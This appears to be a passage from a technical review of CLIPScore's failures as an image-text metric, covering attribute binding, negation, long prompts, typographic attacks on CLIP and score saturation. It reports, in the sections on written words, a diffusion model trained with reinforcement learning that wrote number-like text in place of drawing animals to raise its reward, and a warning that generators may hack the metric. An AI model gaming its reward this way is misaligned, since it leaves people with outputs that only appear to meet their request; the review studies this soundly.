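For their own benchmark, SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write plausible wrong captions for COCO photographs. People removed those that were true of the image. The team then selected examples so that plausibility and grammar no longer revealed the true caption, which lowered the text-only models' accuracy to about 50%. The final set has 7,512 pairs of captions. The table shows how often the true caption scored higher. ViT-bigG/14, trained on the public LAION dataset, is the largest of the CLIP models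 tested.

| Change to the caption | OpenAI ViT-B/32 | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | LAION ViT-bigG/14 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | 91% | 94% | 97% | 100% |
| Replace an attribute | 80% | 79% | 88% | 99% |
| Replace a relation | 69% | 65% | 75% | 97% |
| Swap two objects | 61% | 60% | 62% | 99% |
| Swap two attributes | 64% | 62% | 75% | 100% |
| Add an object | 77% | 78% | 92% | 99% |
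| Add an attribute | 69% | 72% | 85% | 99% |

The 91% for replaced objects is close to the 87% that Hessel and colleagues found in 2021 when they replaced a noun phrase. That early success was real, but it came from the easiest kind of edit. The swap results are much worse, and a larger model helps little with swapped objects. The swapped-object test has only 246 cases and a margin of error of about six points, so the differences between models in that row are not meaningful.

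### CLIPScore on captions with many words in common

*An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (Ahmadi and Agrawal, 2023) tested CLIPScore itself. Ahmadi and Agrawal made captions by using a language model to turn questions about photographs, with their answers, into sentences. The wrong captions used incorrect answers that a question-answering model had given, which tend to be plausible. For example, if a picture shows yellow trousers and a red car, such a model might answer that the trousers are red.

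On 38,383 pairs, CLIPScore failed to rank the correct caption above the wrong one 46.3% of the time. The majority vote of five people failed on 15.4% of a sample of 2,000 pairs. Some of the data is flawed, since an expert found that 10 of 100 supposedly wrong answers were right. But even if all the pairs people got wrong were flawed and CLIPScore failed on half of them, it would still fail on about 46% of the rest.

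CLIPScore did better in 2021 in large part because the correct and incorrect captions in those tests shared fewer words. Ahmadi and Agrawal measured this word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.73 in their pairs but only 0.22 in Composite, one of the datasets on which Hessel and colleagues had tested CLIPScore.

CLIPScore often rewards a caption for naming things in the picture, even when the sentence makes no sense. In Ahmadi and Agrawal's tests, which rescaled scores to run from 0 to 1, "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.74 for one photograph, while the correct "The color of the grass is brown" scored 0.41. Across 23,841 sets of captions, replacing the correct answer with the name of an object in the image raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.53. Captions that listed one, two and three objects from the image averaged 0.45, 0.51 and 0.56. A fuller description may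 deserve a higher score, but three-object captions with their words shuffled still averaged 0.54, more than intact two-object captions.

There is less evidence about changes to numbers. Captions made from "how many" questions averaged 0.475 when the answer was wrong and 0.468 when it was right. For "what sport" questions, wrong answers averaged 0.480 and right answers averaged 0.584, as expected. These averages compare different questions about different photographs, so they don't isolate the effect of the number, but they are consistent with CLIPScore's especially low correlation with human ratings on counting prompts.

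Ahmadi and Agrawal tested negation by reversing the answers to 80,530 yes/no questions to make false captions. CLIPScore ranked the false caption above the true one 41.4% of the time. CLIP had chosen the right caption 77% of the time in an older test rebuilt by Hsieh and colleagues, but in that test the wrong caption was the one containing "no" or "not". Fine-tuning CLIP on similar examples raised its accuracy to 99.5%, a result a model can get by learning to mark down any caption with a negation in it. That would be useless for judging a prompt such as "a street with no cars".

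### Prompts longer than 77 tokens

The simplest way to score an image against a prompt that exceeds CLIP's limit of 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) is to cut off the end of the prompt, but the missing text then cannot affect the score. If that text asks for a red umbrella, the score does not measure whether the image includes one.

For *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (2024), Urbanek, Bordes and colleagues paid people to describe 7,805 photographs as fully as possible, region by region. The descriptions averaged 1,111 words, or about 1,280 tokens, compared with about 14 tokens for COCO captions. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, so it could read only the first 6% of a typical description.

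The team had a language model, Llama 2, summarise the descriptions until they were short enough for CLIP. CLIP then had to match regions of a photograph with their summaries, eight at a time. It was right 40% of the time, where guessing would give 12.5%. In a stricter version, each region had five summaries, and the lowest-scoring of them had to score higher than every summary of the other regions. CLIP managed this for 11% of regions. Some summaries had lost the details that set a region apart, so a perfect result may be impossible. But a CLIP model fine-tuned on this kind of data reached 64% on held-out examples of the easier version, so much of the shortfall comes from CLIP rather than the summaries.

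Summarising therefore solves only part of the problem. It lets the score cover material from the end of a long prompt, but it leaves out details throughout.

### Why the cosine barely changes

One explanation is that CLIP seldom needs word order during training to reject the wrong captions in a random batch. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this by shuffling all the words in COCO captions and measuring how often CLIP ranked a correct caption first for each of 5,000 images. It did so 34% of the time, compared with 50% for intact captions. They describe the losses across models as mostly marginal, which understates CLIP's drop of a third. Still, CLIP kept two-thirds of its accuracy without usable word order, on the hard task of finding an image's captions among thousands.

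Another explanation is that CLIP squeezes a whole image or sentence into one vector, which may have no room for which attribute belongs to which object. A toy model shows what would follow. Suppose that a text vector is just the sum of its word vectors. Then "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" both have the vector

$$t = 2w_{\text{a}} + w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{cube}} + w_{\text{and}} + w_{\text{blue}} + w_{\text{sphere}}$$

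and so have the same cosine with every possible image.

In a toy model that ignores "a" and "and" and gives red, blue, green, cube and sphere one dimension each, both captions become (1, 1, 0, 1, 1). If a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere has that vector too, its cosine with each caption is 1. Its cosine with "a red cube and a green sphere", whose vector is (1, 0, 1, 1, 1), is 3/4. The toy model thus detects a replaced word but not a swap, much like CLIP on SugarCrepe. Unlike the toy model, CLIP's text encoder takes account of word positions, which is why CLIP does better than chance at picking out scrambled captions.

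In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether CLIP's vectors lack information about which attribute belongs to which object. For computer-generated scenes with two objects, CLIP chose the true caption over one with swapped attributes 50% to 56% of the time. The researchers then trained linear classifiers to name the attribute of a given object, some using only the image vectors and others only the text vectors. On combinations of attribute and object not seen in training, the classifiers were right 95% to 99% of the time for images and 99% to 100% for text. Guessing would have been right 12% or 25% of the time, depending on the dataset.

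As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders only to recognise which attributes were present, with no reward for linking them to objects. Classifiers still recovered the links 66% of the time from the image vectors and 85% from the text vectors, so similar results on CLIP's vectors call for some caution. CLIP's vectors did clearly better than the controls, so they do contain binding information, and a single vector has room for it, at least for simple scenes.

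Extending the toy model shows how both vectors could contain the binding information without it affecting their cosine. In one added dimension, only text vectors record the binding, as +0.5 for the true caption and −0.5 for the swapped one. In another, only image vectors record it, as +0.5. Because these entries are in different dimensions, they are never multiplied together, and both captions have a cosine of 4/4.25, or 0.94, with the image. If a linear transformation moves the text entry into the image's dimension, the true caption's cosine rises to 1 and the swapped caption's falls to 3.75/4.25, or 0.88. Koishigarina and colleagues applied a learned linear transformation to CLIP's text vectors and report improved binding on ARO, SugarCrepe and COCO.

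This fits well with the explanation based on training. Training on random batches does little to make the two encoders record bindings in a way that the cosine can compare.

### Attempts at repair

If easy batches are the cause, harder ones should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with hard negatives, meaning images that closely resemble the right one and captions with swapped words. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 71% on ARO's attribution test, compared with 62% for CLIP, and 86% on COCO word order, compared with 46%.

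In SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of CLIP ViT-B/32 and tested them on swapped captions. On swaps made in the older way, the best version trained with hard negatives reached 94%, up from 72% for the original CLIP. On SugarCrepe's swaps, the best version reached only 76%, up from 63%, and fine-tuning on COCO without hard negatives accounted for more than half of that gain.

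Fine-tuning can also introduce new errors. On ARO, NegCLIP's accuracy rose from 54% to 75% for "in front of" but fell from 56% to 29% for "behind". Ordinary fine-tuning on COCO had a similar effect, so the hard negatives are probably not the cause. COCO captions may tend to mention the nearer object first, which would teach a model to favour that order whichever preposition the caption uses.

The summarised descriptions from Urbanek and colleagues show another trade-off. The DAC models, which are CLIP models fine-tuned on three million images with machine-written captions, distinguished true summaries from altered ones 82% to 84% of the time, compared with 61% for CLIP. But they were slightly worse than CLIP at matching regions with their summaries, at 37% to 38%. The improvement on altered summaries may be partly an artefact, because some of them are obviously garbled, such as one that begins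 "A pump stands metal water black in square town".

A longer text window would let the score depend on the end of a long prompt. It would not by itself fix binding, since CLIP fails at it even on captions of fewer than ten words.

A recent variant changes the image representation instead. Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026) argue in *RA-ClipScore* that a single vector for the whole image loses fine detail, so they also use the vectors that CLIP computes for small patches. Their metric compares how often and where attributes appear in generated and training images. Because it scores each attribute separately, even when it analyses two together, it could confirm that a picture contains something red and a cube without showing that the cube is red.

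The repairs so far have reduced the fault without removing it. They also do nothing for scores computed with the original ViT-B/32 or ViT-L/14.

### Errors in generated images

These tests show what CLIPScore can miss, but not how often generated images contain such errors. Apart from the computer-generated scenes, they use photographs, and the researchers chose the edits. If generators almost never swap colours, CLIPScore's failure to detect swapped colours would have little effect on a comparison between them.

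Generators also make mistakes that are easier to detect than swapping two colours. In the toy model, suppose the prompt asks for a red cube and a blue sphere, but the generator makes both objects red. The image vector then lacks blue, and its cosine with the prompt vector falls from 1 to 0.87. If the generator swaps the two colours instead, the cosine stays at 1.

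## Tests that put written words into the image

Some researchers have tested CLIP by adding words to images, because it responds to writing in an image as well as to the objects in it. If someone sticks a note with the word "taxi" on it next to a clock, CLIP may place the photograph closer to the text "taxi" than to "clock".

A generated image can get a high CLIPScore because it contains part of the prompt as written words, even if the scene the prompt describes is missing. When a prompt does ask for writing, such as a shop sign that reads "BAKERY", the score may be nearly the same for the correct spelling and for "BAKREY".

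### Typographic attacks

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that it was learning to read. They examined single neurons (the small units that make up a network) in CLIP's image encoder and found many that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. OpenAI's summary of the work gives the example of a neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

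A typographic attack adds misleading words to an image so that a model classifies it by the words. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* tested this automatically on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, by pasting a short text at eight fixed positions on each. The text changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels. Adding "trash" made the model predict "waste container" 95% of the time, "shark" led to "great white shark" 62% of the time, and "meow" led to "Siamese cat" 47% of the time.

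The researchers had searched for texts that worked well, so these are not typical success rates. They also used classifiers trained on CLIP's image features, not the cosine with a prompt, so the test doesn't measure how much writing changes a CLIPScore. Still, the writing in the "meow" result must have worked partly through its meaning, because the class name "Siamese cat" doesn't contain that word.

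Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, found the same link without using an adversarial attack. They gave CLIP's image encoder a photograph and a set of pictures that each showed only a written class name, then checked which name's vector was closest to the photograph's. The closest name was correct for 16% of photographs across 365 kinds of place and 11% across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while guessing would be right less than 0.3% of the time. CLIP's usual method, which compares the photograph with vectors from the text encoder, did much better (37% and 57%), so a written word is only a partial substitute for the thing it names.

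### Why matching letters lowers the training loss

CLIP's training rewards matching the text in an image to the words in its caption. Suppose one image in a batch of 32,768 is a book cover and its caption repeats the title. Hardly any of the other captions will contain those words, so a model can find the right pair by matching the letters to the caption, without recognising anything else in the picture. This lowers the contrastive loss as much as recognising the cover illustration would.

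*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023; not the group behind VQAScore) measured how often this shortcut is available in LAION-2B, a public dataset of about two billion image-caption pairs from the web. Text-recognition software found writing in 54.6% of the images, and 33% of all images contained at least one written word that also appeared in the caption. About 15% of all caption words appeared in the image with exactly the same spelling, or 30% when the team allowed small differences to make up for misread letters.

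OpenAI did not train the original CLIP on LAION-2B, which probably contains more writing than the web as a whole. LAION-2B's makers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28, which favours images that contain words from their captions. In Conceptual 12M, a dataset built without CLIP, Lin and colleagues found writing in 37% of the images, and 6% of the caption words appeared in the pictures. So the shortcut exists in web data even without CLIP filtering, though less often.

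The team also trained small CLIP models from scratch, each on three million image-caption pairs. In one set, every image contained writing, but no caption shared a word with the writing in its image. A model trained on that set classified 13.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, about the same as one trained on a random sample (13.1%). When every caption word also appeared in the image, accuracy fell to 1.3%. Those captions were probably shorter, which may explain part of the fall. But most of it came from captions repeating the writing, rather than from the writing itself, because the model could then lower its loss without learning much about objects.

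### How much writing adds to the score

To estimate how much written words affect CLIPScore, Lin and colleagues painted over the text in LAION images with colours from the surrounding area and recomputed the cosine with the caption. Painting over part of a picture can lower the cosine for other reasons, so as a control they also painted over areas where a different image had its text. They used OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the backbone of the original CLIPScore.

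| Image | Mean cosine | Original CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| No writing detected | 0.322 | 0.81 |
| With writing, unaltered | 0.336 | 0.84 |
| All writing painted over | 0.297 | 0.74 |
| Control for all writing | 0.326 | 0.82 |
| Only words from the caption painted over | 0.299 | 0.75 |
| Control for words from the caption | 0.334 | 0.84 |

Compared with the controls, removing all the writing lowers the cosine by 0.029, and removing only the words that the caption repeats lowers it by 0.035. Those repeated words seem to account for the whole effect. At CLIP's logit scale of 100, a difference of 0.029 multiplies a caption's weight in the training loss by about 18 (e^2.9). On EditBench, the best and worst of four generators differed by 2.4 points, which is 0.024 if those scores are cosines times 100, and so smaller than the effect of removing the writing.

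The LAION figure probably overstates how much text raises the score of an average web image. Some pairs are in the dataset only because their text lifted them above the 0.28 cut-off, and their scores will fall a long way when it is removed. Text can also lower a score. Some images had a higher cosine after the team removed their text, which can happen when the text is unrelated to the caption, such as a watermark or a name on a bag.

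Lin and colleagues also tested images of a single word on a plain background. The average cosine between such an image and the same word as text was 0.317 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, almost the same as the 0.322 for LAION pairs without writing. A model of the same size trained on LAION-2B reached 0.368. At least for one-word prompts, an image showing only the written prompt can score about as high as a typical web photograph with its caption. This may work less well for full sentences, since the scores for two-word phrases gradually fell once the text became very long.

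### Newer models

CLIP models released since 2021 are still vulnerable, though often less so than OpenAI's. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested 99 models on 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. A model was correct if the image had a higher cosine similarity with the object's name than with the word on the note. Accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than on copies of the photographs in which the note was blank. The table shows some of the results.

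| Model | Training data | Blank note | Word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99% | 40% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98% | 75% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 99% | 69% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99% | 71% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99% | 81% |

OpenAI's ViT-L/14, a common backbone for CLIPScore, matched 60% of the photographs to the handwritten word instead of the object. SigLIP, a similar model trained with a different loss, did so for almost a fifth of them. Larger models did not reliably make this error less often.

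The training data mattered more. Among ViT-B/16 models, one trained on an unfiltered web collection called CommonPool kept 89% accuracy with the word visible. A model trained on the part of CommonPool that OpenAI's CLIP had scored highly kept only 71%. This suggests that filtering data by CLIP score passes the weakness on to the next model. The filter also changes the data in many other ways, so text in the images may not explain the whole 18-point difference.

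More recent work suggests that the problem remains. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five LAION-2B models, including the very large ViT-bigG/14. The models averaged 82% accuracy on ordinary photographs but only 46% to 58% on four collections of images with misleading text.

These tests fix the image and compare two texts. Someone evaluating a generator would instead fix the prompt "taxi" and compare a clock labelled "taxi" with a picture of a real taxi. The real taxi might well score higher. The results show that writing can outweigh an object in the image vector, but they don't measure how often CLIPScore would score a labelled object above a faithful picture.

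### Prompts that ask for written words

CLIP can tell written words apart fairly well under easy conditions. Materzyńska and colleagues made pictures of 20,000 real English words and 20,000 nonsense strings on plain backgrounds. Given a real word as text, CLIP picked the right picture out of 20,000 in 91% of cases. For nonsense strings, it did so in 79%. Picking a picture to match a given text is the relevant task for generated images, because the text stays fixed while the picture changes.

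CLIP does worse when it has to find the right word for an image, rather than the right image for a word, and the writing is inside a photograph. Choosing from about 20,000 words, it found the right one for 63% of images with real words and 49% of those with nonsense strings, compared with 76% and 62% when the background was plain. A shop sign with an invented brand name is therefore probably harder to score than one with an ordinary word.

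None of these tests systematically measured near misses. Most of the wrong candidates look different from the right one, so a high success rate doesn't show that CLIP would rank "BAKERY" above "BAKREY". There is reason to doubt that it would, because two images in a training batch seldom differ only by a letter or two on a sign.

A metric based on text recognition measures spelling directly. Software reads the words in the image, and the metric then counts the single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn them into the requested text. If d is that number and L is the length of the longer string, a simple score is

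$$\text{spelling score} = 1 - \frac{d}{L}$$

For a sign that should read "BAKERY", the correct spelling scores 1, "BAKRY" scores 0.83 (one missing letter out of six) and "BAKREY" scores 0.67 (two wrong letters). CLIPScore does not depend on the number of errors in this way.

The spelling score ignores the scene. A white page with "BAKERY" on it would also score 1, even if the prompt asked for a street at night. The score also depends on the recognition software. Lin and colleagues found that theirs failed on images with more than about 100 words, and generated lettering may cause other errors. Asking a VQA model whether the text is correct is also unreliable, since PaLI accepted almost any writing as correct.

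### The right words in a poor diagram

In a diagram, having the right words isn't enough. In *DiagramEval*, Liang and You (2025) had three large language models draw diagrams for 361 research papers. They used SigLIP in place of CLIP to compute a CLIPScore between each generated diagram and a machine-written description of the original diagram's layout.

Their own metrics treat a diagram as a set of labelled boxes joined by arrows. Node F1 measures how well the labels match those in the original. Path F1 measures whether one can follow arrows between the same pairs of matched boxes in both diagrams. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of generated items that are correct with the share of original items that the generated diagram includes.

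One diagram had a CLIPScore of 1 and a Path F1 of 0. It included all the text from the layout description but had no clear flow from one part to the next. Liang and You warned that "the generator may hack the metric" just by placing the right words on the page. The warning was hypothetical, since nobody had trained the language models to raise this score. Liang and You also didn't rescore the diagram without its words to confirm that the words caused the high score.

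CLIPScore also agreed poorly with human ratings of diagrams in the wider results. Two researchers judged whether 50 generated diagrams expressed the same logic as the originals. Their ratings correlated at 0.11 with CLIPScore, 0.43 with Node F1 and 0.41 with Path F1. With only 50 diagrams, 0.11 can't be distinguished from no correlation. Node F1 did as well as Path F1 even though it ignores the arrows, so much of the improvement over CLIPScore may come from checking the labels more precisely.

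### Generators that write instead of drawing

There seems to be no well-documented case of a generator learning to write out its prompt through training on a CLIP reward. The closest evidence comes from optimising one image at a time. Materzyńska and colleagues used VQGAN+CLIP, which starts from a random image code and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the image and the prompt. For prompts such as "peas" and "police", the pictures showed both the subject and some letters of the word. Nonsense prompts produced writing more often, presumably because there was nothing else to draw.

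Text-recognition software found writing related to the prompt in very roughly 30% of the images made with ordinary CLIP. This is an estimate based on the differences the paper reports between versions of CLIP, one of which produced almost no detectable words. The criterion was also loose, since a word counted if it shared two letters with the prompt and filled more than a tenth of the picture. Still, the experiment shows that raising an image's CLIP cosine can add words that nobody requested.

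Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) report a clearer case of a trained generator using written words to raise its reward. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, they trained Stable Diffusion on prompts for a given number of animals, and it learned to add text that loosely resembled the number instead of drawing that many animals. The reward came from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and not from CLIP.

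The result is relevant to CLIP because LLaVA models commonly use a CLIP image encoder. But a language model then processes the encoder's output, which can greatly change the outcome. In the sticky-note test, Westerhoff and colleagues measured 34% accuracy for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at a higher image resolution. LLaVA models that used this encoder reached 58% with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 85% with a 34-billion-parameter one.

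The counting experiment therefore shows that a generator can learn to write words in the image as a shortcut when text easily misleads its reward model, but not that a CLIP reward would produce the same behaviour. A generator that spells badly might first learn other ways to raise the cosine similarity, including making images that people can't recognise.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to detect the writing, paint over it and compute the score again. A large drop would identify images whose scores depend on their text. In the LAION experiment, covering unrelated areas the size of all the text lowered the average cosine by 0.010, while covering unrelated areas the size of the words shared with the caption lowered it by only 0.002. Masking only the words from the prompt would therefore damage the rest of the picture less. However, it could miss garbled lettering, and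 it would remove a sign that the prompt had asked for. Prompts that ask for writing need a separate spelling check.

Materzyńska and colleagues instead removed the information from the vectors. They trained a matrix W that reduces CLIP's 512 numbers to 256 and makes a photograph's vector change less when someone pastes a word onto it. With v for the image's vector and c for the text's, the new similarity is

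$$s = \cos(Wv, Wc)$$

On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, this raised accuracy from 49% to 77%. But accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 57% to 50%, and accuracy in matching pictures of real words with their text fell from 76% to 1%. A score based on this version would be almost useless for checking the words on a sign.

Later methods do less damage to object recognition. Attention heads are the parts of the image encoder that control which patches influence its output. Liu and colleagues looked for heads that mainly process writing, then stopped them from passing on information from the patches. One version of the method raised average accuracy on attacked images from 46–58% to 71–77%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.4 points. In the same comparison, *Dyslexify* (2025), which also suppresses selected heads, reached 64–71%. Defense-Prefix,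 which *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes as a learned token placed before the class name, reached 64–70%.

These small losses in accuracy are for recognising objects and don't include any loss in the ability to read. A head that responds to a misleading label may also be needed to recognise a label the prompt requested. Because the papers test classification, it's unclear how much the changes would improve agreement with people about generated images. Similar methods may help VQA-based metrics, since *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that an intervention on the image encoder also made question-answering models more accurate on images with misleading text.

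Training on images without writing addresses the cause of the problem. Lin and colleagues found that removing images with text raised ImageNet accuracy from 31% to 37% when each training set had 12 million pairs. They then trained a CLIP model from scratch on 107 million filtered LAION pairs. Its average cosine for a word on a plain background was 0.163, about half that of OpenAI's CLIP. It also recognised objects less accurately, scoring 53% on ImageNet compared with 63%, but the filter may not be the cause, because the model had about a quarter as much training data.

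The loss of reading ability is clearer in the team's experiments with BLIP. Training it on images without writing raised its success rate at finding the right COCO photograph for a caption from 49% to 50%. On TextCaps, where captions often refer to writing in the picture, the rate fell from 56% to 32%. A scoring model trained this way would probably be harder to fool by writing the prompt in the image, but much worse at checking whether a requested sign is there.

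## Generated images compared with photographs

A photograph should match a caption that someone wrote for it, so researchers can score such pairs alongside generated images to see how CLIPScore rates a good match. If generated images score as high as the photographs even though they visibly follow their captions less closely, a higher score no longer means progress.

Papers call this saturation, but they use the word for three different findings:

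- generated images score as high as photographs that match the caption
- nearly all scores fall in a narrow band
- the metric can't separate strong generators that people can still tell apart

A metric is useless for comparing generators only if it fails to separate them. Generated images might score the same as photographs because they are equally faithful to the text, and scores in a narrow range can still rank generators correctly.

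### Scores and ratings for 1,000 captions

Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) made the best-known comparison in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*. They took 1,000 captions from COCO, generated an image for each caption with each of four systems (LAFITE, CogView2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a small public version of GLIDE), and added the original photographs. Three crowd workers rated each image from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the caption and, separately, for how real it looked.

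| Images | CLIPScore | Raw cosine | Faithfulness rating | Realism rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | 0.82 | 0.328 | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.78 | 0.312 | 4.35 | 3.09 |
| Photographs | 0.76 | 0.304 | 4.78 | 4.49 |
| GLIDE | 0.68 | 0.272 | 2.96 | 2.56 |
| CogView2 | 0.68 | 0.272 | 3.55 | 2.19 |

The scores presumably include the original factor of 2.5, since 0.76 would be implausibly high for a raw cosine. If so, dividing by 2.5 gives raw cosines on which Stable Diffusion is only 0.008 ahead of the photographs and LAFITE 0.024.

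The photographs ranked first in the human ratings but third by CLIPScore. The metric could still detect poor matches, since it scored GLIDE and CogView2 well below the photographs, in line with the human ratings. However, its scores did not reflect the 0.59-point difference between those two generators in the human ratings.

Faithfulness ratings and CLIPScores are easier to compare in standard deviations. Otani and colleagues calculated that Stable Diffusion's faithfulness ratings were 0.67 standard deviations below those of the photographs, and LAFITE's were 1.45 below. A plausible standard deviation for CLIPScore is 0.07, which is roughly the figure for individual images in *JoLT* (2026). That paper, on high-resolution image generation, used the same backbone as the original CLIPScore. With this standard deviation, Stable Diffusion's CLIPScore would be about 0.3 standard deviations above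 that of the photographs, and LAFITE's would be about 0.9 above.

Noisy ratings are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Krippendorff's α for faithfulness was 0.48 on COCO, which gives the average of three raters a reliability of about 0.73. Averaging over 1,000 images removes most of the remaining noise. Raters agreed less on PartiPrompts (α = 0.40) and DrawBench (α = 0.19), two sets of prompts written to test generators. Those sets have no matching photographs, so the comparison with photographs uses only COCO.

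Raters might also have marked images down for looking artificial. They were instructed to judge only the content, and they seem to have done so at least in part, since they rated LAFITE's images more faithful than GLIDE's and CogView2's even though LAFITE's looked the least real.

Human evaluation can also look nearly saturated if the raters are careless. In a pilot with 100 photographs and 100 Stable Diffusion images, the least carefully screened workers gave the photographs an average faithfulness rating of 4.94 and the generated images 4.63. Workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification gave 4.81 and 4.18, a gap about twice as large.

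### Why LAFITE and Stable Diffusion scored so high

Otani and colleagues explain the two high scores differently. LAFITE's training included a loss computed with CLIP, so the generator may have learned to raise the cosine similarity without producing images that match the captions better. This is plausible, but the study did not include a version of LAFITE trained without that loss, and the four generators differ in many other ways.

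Stable Diffusion was not trained to raise a CLIP score, although it uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts. The paper's explanation for Stable Diffusion's scores is that even a photograph and its true caption have vectors some distance apart, and the model's images now fall within that distance. The paper concludes that CLIPScore is "already saturated" and may no longer be useful for evaluating the best generators.

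The gap of 0.02 between Stable Diffusion and the photographs is too large to be sampling error. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.07, the standard error is about 0.002 for an average of 1,000 scores and about 0.003 for the difference between two such independent averages. The gap is more than six times the latter. Even if the gap before rounding was only 0.01, it would still be about three times the standard error.

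CLIPScore can probably distinguish Stable Diffusion's images from photographs, but it ranks them in the opposite order to people. Otani and colleagues write that it cannot discriminate between them, but they report significance tests only for the human ratings, not for CLIPScore. A reversed ranking is worse than a lack of sensitivity, because scoring more images would only make the wrong order more certain.

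### Whether photographs should score highest

A photograph does not necessarily have the highest possible cosine similarity with its caption, because a short caption leaves out most of what the photograph shows. A photograph captioned "a man on a bicycle" may also show shops, parked cars and other people. A generator given only that caption can omit these, which may give its image a higher similarity.

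Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, describe this effect with a formula. Let I(t) be the information in the text, I(v) the information in the image, and I(v;t) the information they share. The paper approximates the CLIP score as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\, I(v)}}$$

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information and two images show all of it. If one image contains 5 units in total, the formula gives 4/√20, or 0.89. If the other contains 10 because it has a detailed background, the formula gives 4/√40, or 0.63. The plainer image scores higher even though both are equally faithful.

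The formula is an analogy, since CLIP's training does not make its cosine equal to this ratio. The paper's data support it only weakly. Ba and colleagues added a third image to pairs that users had already compared. A stronger generator made this image from a more elaborate prompt, and they treated it as the best of the three. CLIP scored it above the user's preferred image 52.8% of the time. A penalty for detail should have pushed that figure below 50%, unless other improvements cancelled it out. The result also concerns general quality, since they did not measure the third image's faithfulness to the original prompt.

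A generated image outscoring a photograph is not by itself evidence of an error. In the COCO comparison, the evidence is that human raters rated the photographs higher. They judged how well the images matched the same short captions, so extra objects in a photograph gave them little reason to lower its rating.

Extra detail may not fully explain why generated images score high. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Relevance Bias*, compared photographs from COCO and Flickr30k with generated images meant to match their content. They had a language model merge each photograph's five captions, made several images from the result with Stable Diffusion XL, and kept the one whose CLIP image vector was closest to the photograph's. For COCO, people judged the photograph more relevant to a caption in 45% of cases, the generated image more relevant in 12%, and the two equally relevant in the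 rest. Yet image-search models tended to rank the generated images above the photographs when a collection contained both.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to some shared property of generated images that image encoders capture, raising the images' similarity to search queries. If CLIP's image encoder does the same, generated images would get higher CLIPScores whatever the prompt. However, the search models included FLAVA, ALIGN and BEIT-3, which are not CLIP models. The selection step may also have favoured generated images that encoders tend to score highly. The experiment makes such a bias in CLIPScore more plausible but does not measure it.

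### Images that already match well

Researchers can test without photographs whether CLIPScore still agrees with people when an image shows most of its prompt. Nam, Im and colleagues (2024), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, did this with Rich-HF, a dataset of generated images with human faithfulness scores. Across the 955 test images, CLIPScore with ViT-B/32 had a Pearson correlation (a measure of how closely two sets of values follow a straight line) of only 0.19 with the human scores.

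They then divided the images into five groups by human score and computed the correlation within each. CLIPScore did worst in the groups that people had rated as good matches. Some weakness is inevitable because the human scores within a group differ little, but this affects every group, and Nam and colleagues' variant, F-CLIPScore, did worst among poor matches instead. F-CLIPScore uses CLIP's gradients to find words that seem to conflict with the image.

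The result fits how recent generators behave, since few of the images had low human scores. The groups where CLIPScore does badly therefore matter most for comparing good generators.

Examples from the same paper suggest a cause. CLIPScore was high for captions with distinctive words that fit the image, such as "zebra" or "superman", even when another word was obviously wrong. It was low for some fully correct captions made of common words such as "man" and "car". Once the main objects are present, differences in wording may affect the score more than a small mistake in the picture. This problem should be smaller when all the images share one prompt.

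### Scores over repeated edits

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five image-editing models by putting images through five successive rounds of editing. Each round used the same kind of instruction, such as changing the picture to represent traditional clothing in Korea. The study covered six countries, and 17 experts judged images of their own country.

CLIPScore rose by an average of 0.7% from the first image to the last, while the human quality score fell by 44%. The human score fell by about 3% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and by more than 50% for each of the other four models, according to the paper's summary. CLIPScore rose on average for three of those four but fell by about 3% for NextStep, which had the largest fall in human ratings.

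This is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it appears, because the human score averages two ratings, one for image quality and one for cultural representation. An edited picture can become blurred or distorted but still show the requested clothing, and in that case CLIPScore should not fall. The cultural rating is closer to a measure of faithfulness, because the instructions specified a particular country and period, but the reported 44% combines both ratings.

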